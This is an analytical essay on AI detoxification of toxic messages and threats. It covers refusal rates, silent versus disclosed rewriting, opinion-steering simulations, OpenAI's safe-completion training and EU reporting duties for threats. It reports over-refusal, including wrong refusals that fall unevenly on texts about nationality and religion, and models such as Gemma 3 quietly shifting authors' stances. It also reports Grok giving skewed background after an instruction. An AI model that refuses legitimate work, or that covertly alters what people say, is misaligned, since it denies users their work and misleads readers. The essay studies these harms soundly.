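Most of the models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards, and no published study appears to give refusal rates for the current leading models on detoxification. The closest recent figures come from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), which asked nine models to improve Twitter posts about subjects such as abortion, feminism and Donald Trump. Some of the posts were hateful or otherwise offensive.

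GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest GPT model tested, refused 0.45% of the time, while gpt-oss-20b refused 8.89% of the time on the same task. The other seven models all refused less than 2% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with those for detoxification, because most of the posts were not toxic. The definition of refusal was also narrower than the one Im and colleagues used, since it excluded moralising replies that somebody could have posted. But the twentyfold difference between two GPT models is further evidence that refusal rates depend heavily on the model.

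A model that rarely refuses may still change what people say. Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to keep each writer's voice and meaning, then measured how strongly each post supported or opposed its subject before and after editing. Gemma 3 12B refused only about 1% of the time, but it shifted posts about feminism towards supporting it, including posts by people who opposed it.

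## What a rewriter should do with such a message

The table shows five ways a program could respond to the non-detoxifiable message "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives".

| Option | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't make this acceptable without changing what it claims." |
| Rewrite with a warning | "Feminists often put their careers before their families", with a notice that the meaning may have changed |
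| Soften and say so | "Feminists are less likely to be good mothers or wives", with a notice that this is a weaker claim |
| Leave unchanged and flag | The original goes to a moderator, who decides whether to publish it |
| Rewrite silently | "Feminists often put their careers before their families", with no notice |

A rewriter can warn the user that the meaning may have changed, or it can describe how it softened the message. A detector like DetoxLLM's is enough for a warning. Describing the change is harder, because the program has to work out which claim became weaker or disappeared, but it is more useful to someone who doesn't want to compare the two texts word by word.

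### The argument against silent rewriting

The case against rewriting these messages silently has four steps:

1. A program that shows a rewrite in place of the original implies that the two mean the same.
2. No non-toxic rewrite of a non-detoxifiable message means the same as the original.
3. Silently rewriting such a message therefore misleads readers about what the author said and puts words in the author's mouth.
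4. A program should not do this without a very good reason.

Step 2 follows from the definition of a non-detoxifiable message, once a project has decided how much meaning a rewrite may lose. Step 1 is easier to dispute, because a platform could announce that it edits posts for politeness, as newspapers do with readers' letters. But newspaper readers still expect the opinions in those letters to be the writers' own, and a general announcement would not tell a platform's users which posts had changed.

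Rewriting such a message without telling anyone can harm both readers and authors. Readers of the rewritten sentence about feminists' careers would underestimate the author's contempt. Someone could reasonably ask the author for evidence about how feminists balance work and family, and the author might then have to defend a criticism they never made.

The argument no longer applies if the author agrees to the particular rewrite, because the author has then chosen to say something else. People often write an angry draft and send a calmer letter, and the recipient has no general right to see the draft. Accepting terms of service that allow editing is not enough, because someone who does so has not agreed to express a new opinion about feminists.

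Readers may also prefer a milder text, which is a good reason to offer a filter they can switch on themselves, as long as it marks altered posts and lets them see the originals. Their preference does not justify altering a post for everyone, because a moderator, a journalist or the person under attack may need to know what the author wrote.

A different defence is that removing toxicity matters more than keeping every detail. Khondaker and colleagues take this view when they choose a rewriter for DetoxLLM. A version of LLaMA-2 trained on *ParaDetox* kept much more of the content than the model they chose (85% similarity, compared with 58%), but only 73% of its output was non-toxic, compared with 96%. They considered non-toxic output more important, even if it meant "a few alterations to the input".

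Changing some of the meaning to remove toxicity may be sensible for a rude complaint whose main point survives. In a non-detoxifiable message, though, the change affects the main claim or the act itself. Deleting the message would remove just as much toxicity without attributing anything to the author. Rewriting would also preserve little, because these messages often have no other content. Khondaker and colleagues do not recommend silent rewriting, since DetoxLLM adds warnings.

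### The cost of each mistake

A program can wrongly refuse a message that has a faithful rewrite, or rewrite a message that has none. A wrong refusal wastes the author's time and may keep a legitimate complaint from being heard. Wrong refusals also affect some people more than others, because models refuse texts about nationality and religion unusually often. A wrong rewrite misleads readers about what the author said.

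Let *p* be the probability that a message has no faithful rewrite, *R* the cost of a wrong refusal and *W* the cost of a wrong rewrite. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, and rewriting has an expected cost of *pW*. Refusing is therefore better when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *W*)

If a wrong rewrite and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the program should refuse only when *p* is above 50%. If a wrong rewrite is nine times as bad, it should refuse whenever *p* is above 10%. If a wrong rewrite is only a quarter as bad, it should refuse only when *p* is above 80%. These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured how bad either mistake is, but they show why one rule would not suit every use of a rewriter.

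A warning often does less harm than either mistake, because it lets the user reject a bad rewrite and wastes only a few seconds if it is wrong. But people may stop reading warnings if many are wrong, and many of DetoxLLM's could be.

### Writing aids

A wrong rewrite usually does little harm in a writing aid, because the author can reject it. In their paper on the multilingual corpus, Dementieva and colleagues write that communication platforms should ideally offer detoxified text as "suggestions, rather than forced corrections".

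Authors, unlike a faithful rewriter, can also change their minds about what to say. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested how often people do so when software gives them a chance. Their six-week experiment on Twitter included 219,052 people who had each tried to send an offensive reply in English. Twitter randomly assigned half of them to see a prompt before such a reply went out, at most twice a day. The prompt showed the reply and let the author send, edit or delete it, but did not suggest new wording.

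Most authors sent the reply anyway. Katsaros and colleagues also compared 100 edited replies with the first versions, which gives this rough breakdown for every 1,000 prompted replies:

| What the author did | Replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Sent it unchanged | 690 |
| Cancelled it | 90 |
| Edited it to be less offensive | 81 |
| Edited it, but left it about as offensive | 132 |
| Edited it to be more offensive | 7 |

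The prompt led people to cancel or soften about one reply in six. Cancelling is a good outcome for a message with no acceptable version, but a program that must always produce a rewrite cannot achieve it.

Over the six weeks, people who saw prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts do not seem to have discouraged people from joining conversations. About 13% fewer people in the prompted group went on to write five offensive replies. Other users' replies to the prompted posts were also slightly less likely to count as offensive (2.9%) than replies to similar posts in the other group (3.1%).

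The experiment was large and randomized, so the prompt probably caused the fall. But the same algorithm selected which replies to prompt and later counted the offensive ones. Some users only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks, and if the algorithm missed these disguised words, it would have exaggerated the improvement. Any exaggeration is probably small, because such edits made up only about 4% of prompted replies. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

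The prompts also became less effective with repetition. People were most likely to cancel or edit a reply the first time they were prompted. Annotators in an earlier check had agreed that 95% of the selected replies were toxic, so frequent errors do not explain the decline. A detector that is often wrong would probably lose people's attention faster.

Katsaros and colleagues did not separate rude replies from non-detoxifiable ones, and they did not test suggested rewrites. A suggested rewrite might lead more people to edit, because accepting one takes less effort than writing their own. It might also lead them to post an opinion they don't hold.

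### What softening does to a claim

Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization*, built a tool that suggests less hateful wording for posts. They aimed to reduce the hatred as a first step, rather than make posts harmless, because they thought that asking people to remove all of it at once might backfire.

They rated how hateful 4,423 posts were from 1 to 10 and wrote milder versions of 3,027. They left out posts that were already fairly mild or had no obviously hateful phrase, so the sentence about feminists might not have qualified. Their program estimates a post's rating and, if it is above 5, finds the hateful phrases and replaces only those. It then checks that the new rating is no higher than 5. *HCDIR* (2023) similarly finds the words that make a comment hateful and then weakens them.

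Twenty people judged the program's output. The average hate rating fell from 7.7 to 4.08, and the output scored 4.16 out of 5 for adequacy, which mainly measured whether the meaning had survived. On posts from Reddit, Facebook and Gab, a social network with little moderation, adequacy was only 1.9 to 2.7. Output also scored lower for adequacy if it was still as hateful as the original, but that is unlikely to explain the drop, because the rewritten posts from those sites had low hate ratings of around 3.2 or 3.3. The program probably made these posts less hateful by removing meaning.

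Even the versions that people wrote often changed the claim:

| Original | Softened version | Hate rating |
|---|---|---|
| An immigrant "should be hung or shot" | "This immigrant should be punished" | 8 to 4 |
| Repeated demands to build a border wall | "Ask them to leave the nation" | 8 to 4 |
| "Women Can't live with them Can't shoot them" | "Women Can't live with them can't speak to them" | 6 to 3 |

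The first version replaces a killing with an unspecified punishment. The second changes a demand to keep people out into a demand that people already in the country leave. The program also made mistakes that any author would probably reject. It changed a slur to "Mexicans", although the original named no nationality. It also changed the same post's demand to stop "natives" from speaking to any European into a demand to stop them from speaking to anyone.

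These results support softening a message only if the author can see what has changed. "This rewrite replaces the call for death with a call for punishment" would be a good notice. An author who never meant the call for violence literally could accept the milder version, and one who did would know that the meaning had changed.

Explaining why the original is toxic could also help. Khondaker and colleagues asked two people to judge DetoxLLM's explanations for 100 toxic texts, and 70% of the explanations received the top grade for being convincing. This is only weak evidence that explanations change behaviour, because the judges had not written the texts, and people are probably harder to convince that their own messages are toxic.

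### When authors accept biased suggestions

An author's consent is less reassuring if they do not notice what they are agreeing to. In the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to feminism and to every other subject in the Twitter data except atheism. The researchers counted only edits that stayed on the author's original side of the issue, so an author could easily have accepted these changes without noticing them.

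To estimate what would happen if many people accepted such edits, they used a mathematical model in which opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is

λ × (their original opinion) + (1 − λ) × (the average opinion they see from others)

where λ is the person's stubbornness. The average gives more weight to people with more influence. In the simplest version, an AI system edits every post and changes an opinion *x* to

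*mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

where ν is the position towards which the AI system pulls people, and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull.

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

With λ = 0.2 and *m* = 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9. An AI system that moved the average post by 0.02 would eventually move the average opinion by nearly 0.06, because people respond to edited posts and then write new ones that the system edits again. If people are stubborn enough, the multiplier falls below 1, and the average opinion moves less than the system moved the average post.

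Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with Gemma 3 editing posts about abortion for 60% of them. Across a range of assumptions about stubbornness and starting opinions, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Nobody has observed such a shift on a real platform, and most of the original posts were not toxic. Still, a detoxification tool could have the same effect if it softened criticism of one group more than criticism of another.

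The evidence supports having a writing aid soften the message, describe the change and keep the original on the screen. The author should be able to reject the suggestion, edit it or drop the message. If the program cannot find a useful milder version, it should refuse and explain why. Developers should also test whether its suggestions favour one side of a political issue, because individual authors cannot see that pattern.

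### Platforms that rewrite posts for readers

A wrong rewrite does much more harm when a platform changes a post after its author has submitted it, because readers see words the author never approved. The platform should therefore stop rewriting at a much lower value of *p* than a writing aid should.

One argument for rewriting anyway is that milder posts may spread less. Masud and colleagues trained a program on Reddit data to predict how many comments a post would receive, and it predicted significantly fewer for the softened versions of hateful posts. But the program used only the text, not the author's followers or the time of posting, and no real readers saw the posts. Hiding a hateful post would also limit its spread, without attributing a different opinion to its author.

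The platform should leave the original post unchanged and send it to a moderator. While it is waiting, the platform can hide it behind a notice or a neutral description of its claim, so nobody has to read the abuse.

Automatic descriptions can be misleading too. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X, formerly Twitter, that uses the language model Grok to give readers background on a post. Using X's published instructions, they ran Grok on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported it and 4% opposed it.

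The researchers traced the difference to an instruction that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A platform that describes hidden posts could reduce this risk by limiting each description to the author's claim, with no added evidence or background. It could also test the descriptions on pairs of posts that make the same claim about different groups.

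Sending posts to moderators is slow and expensive, and the delay is a real drawback if the detector has flagged an ordinary complaint. The platform could reduce the delay by showing the author the flag and inviting them to revise the post. The rewriter would then be a writing aid, which is a simpler problem because the author could approve any change.

Disclosure matters here because the law may not require much of it. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act are unlikely to prevent AI systems from shifting the opinions in people's posts. They read the AI Act's disclosure rule for AI-generated text as mainly covering text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and think platforms would usually fall outside it.

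If a reader has switched on a filter, it can show a softened version of the post, as long as it labels the change and keeps the original available. For other readers, who wouldn't know that the platform had edited the post, hiding it is better than rewriting it.

### A model's own answers

A chatbot that has drafted a toxic answer can write a new one or refuse, because there is usually no human author to misrepresent. A faithful rewrite of a hateful draft would be undesirable because it would keep the hateful claim.

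OpenAI's work on safe completions describes how to train a model to do this. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained models to choose between three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general information but leaves out dangerous details
- a refusal that briefly explains the reason and suggests an alternative.

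During training, each response receives a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a high reward if it explains itself well and offers something useful. The joint score for detoxification gives no such credit.

For example, suppose a user asks for a speech arguing that feminists make bad mothers. To use made-up scores, a hateful speech might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare apology might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that declined to demean feminists but offered to discuss research on work and family life might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

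OpenAI tested the method by training two otherwise similar models, one with safe completions and one with ordinary refusals. Human reviewers compared their answers to requests about illegal or harmful activities. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, less helpful in 30%, and equally helpful in the rest.

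A larger automatic test used about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, some of which involved hate speech. On malicious requests, the safe-completion model's safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The researchers all worked at OpenAI, and they did not test detoxification. Their results support explained refusals and safer alternatives in a model's own answers, but are little evidence of how well a model would rewrite someone else's message.

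*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusal and changes only the form of the reply, adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. This suits a request to detoxify a hateful claim, because the model can explain that a polite version would change the meaning and offer to describe the claim or write a different argument.

A chatbot translating someone else's abusive letter shouldn't write a new message in its place. It should translate any threats accurately, perhaps with a content warning, or say clearly what it has left out. Developers also need a record of toxic drafts that a filter replaced. Otherwise they might not know how often the model produces such text.

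### Threats

Threats need separate treatment because rewriting one can hide a danger as well as an opinion. If a program turns a threat against a witness into a mild complaint, the witness who reads it has no reason to call the police or stay with a friend. A wrong rewrite could therefore easily be a hundred times as harmful as a wrong refusal. If it is, the program should refuse to rewrite a message when there is at least about a 1% chance that the threat is real.

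The writer's agreement does not fully solve the problem either. A writing aid can encourage someone to drop a threat, and many angry people would be glad it did, but it should not turn an open threat into a veiled one. The safest response is to refuse to reword the threat and offer to help with any legitimate request behind it. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar policy for ChatGPT, which should politely refuse if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

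A platform should never deliver a softened threat as if it were the original. It can put the message behind a notice such as "This message may contain a threat", so the recipient can choose when to read it. The recipient should also be able to save the exact words and report them.

Platforms in the European Union may have to report some threats themselves. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store content that users provide. A service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety" of someone has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. This duty has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to all hosting services within its scope since February 2024, according to *Notification obligation pursuant to Article 18 of the Digital Services Act*,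 a guidance page from Germany's federal criminal police (BKA).

The service must provide all the relevant information it has. According to the law's introductory notes, this should include the content where relevant, the time of publication and an explanation of the suspicion. A platform that replaced a threat and discarded the original could not supply the most important evidence. A platform that uses a rewriter therefore needs to store the original text securely, even if no reader ever sees it.

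Article 18 does not cover every threat. A threat to kill a witness would be a much clearer case than a threat to break their windows, which targets property but might still endanger someone. The BKA leaves the first assessment to the service, which has to judge each case by its content. The BKA's categories for reports, which include terrorism, hate crime and violence, are only examples.

Services have complained that the rule is hard to apply. BSA (2026), a software industry group, asked the European Commission to clarify which crimes count and what triggers the duty, and pointed out that services often have little context for what they see. BSA represents companies that have to comply, so it has an interest in a narrower duty, but the difficulty is real. For example, it is unclear whether a service has learned of a threat if its software has flagged a message that no employee has read.

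The European Commission consulted on these matters between November 2025 and January 2026. Its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) lists the scope of the crimes and the choice of national authority among the consultation's subjects.

Chatbot companies also report some users to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company did not break the figure down, so we can't tell how many involved a written threat. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), she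 allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun. Anthropic's human reviewers had flagged the conversation and reported it.

Neither company had been asked to detoxify a message, but the Florida case shows why a refusal may not be enough. A chatbot that only refused to rewrite a credible threat would leave the person in danger unaware of it. Reporting every flagged message would also be harmful, because many violent messages are jokes or exaggerations, and police could question someone who only wanted a noisy golf spectator to be quiet.

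A person should read the original message and the surrounding conversation before a company reports a threat, and quickly if the danger seems immediate. The reviewer needs the exact words because a softened version might leave out the name, date or weapon that made the threat credible.
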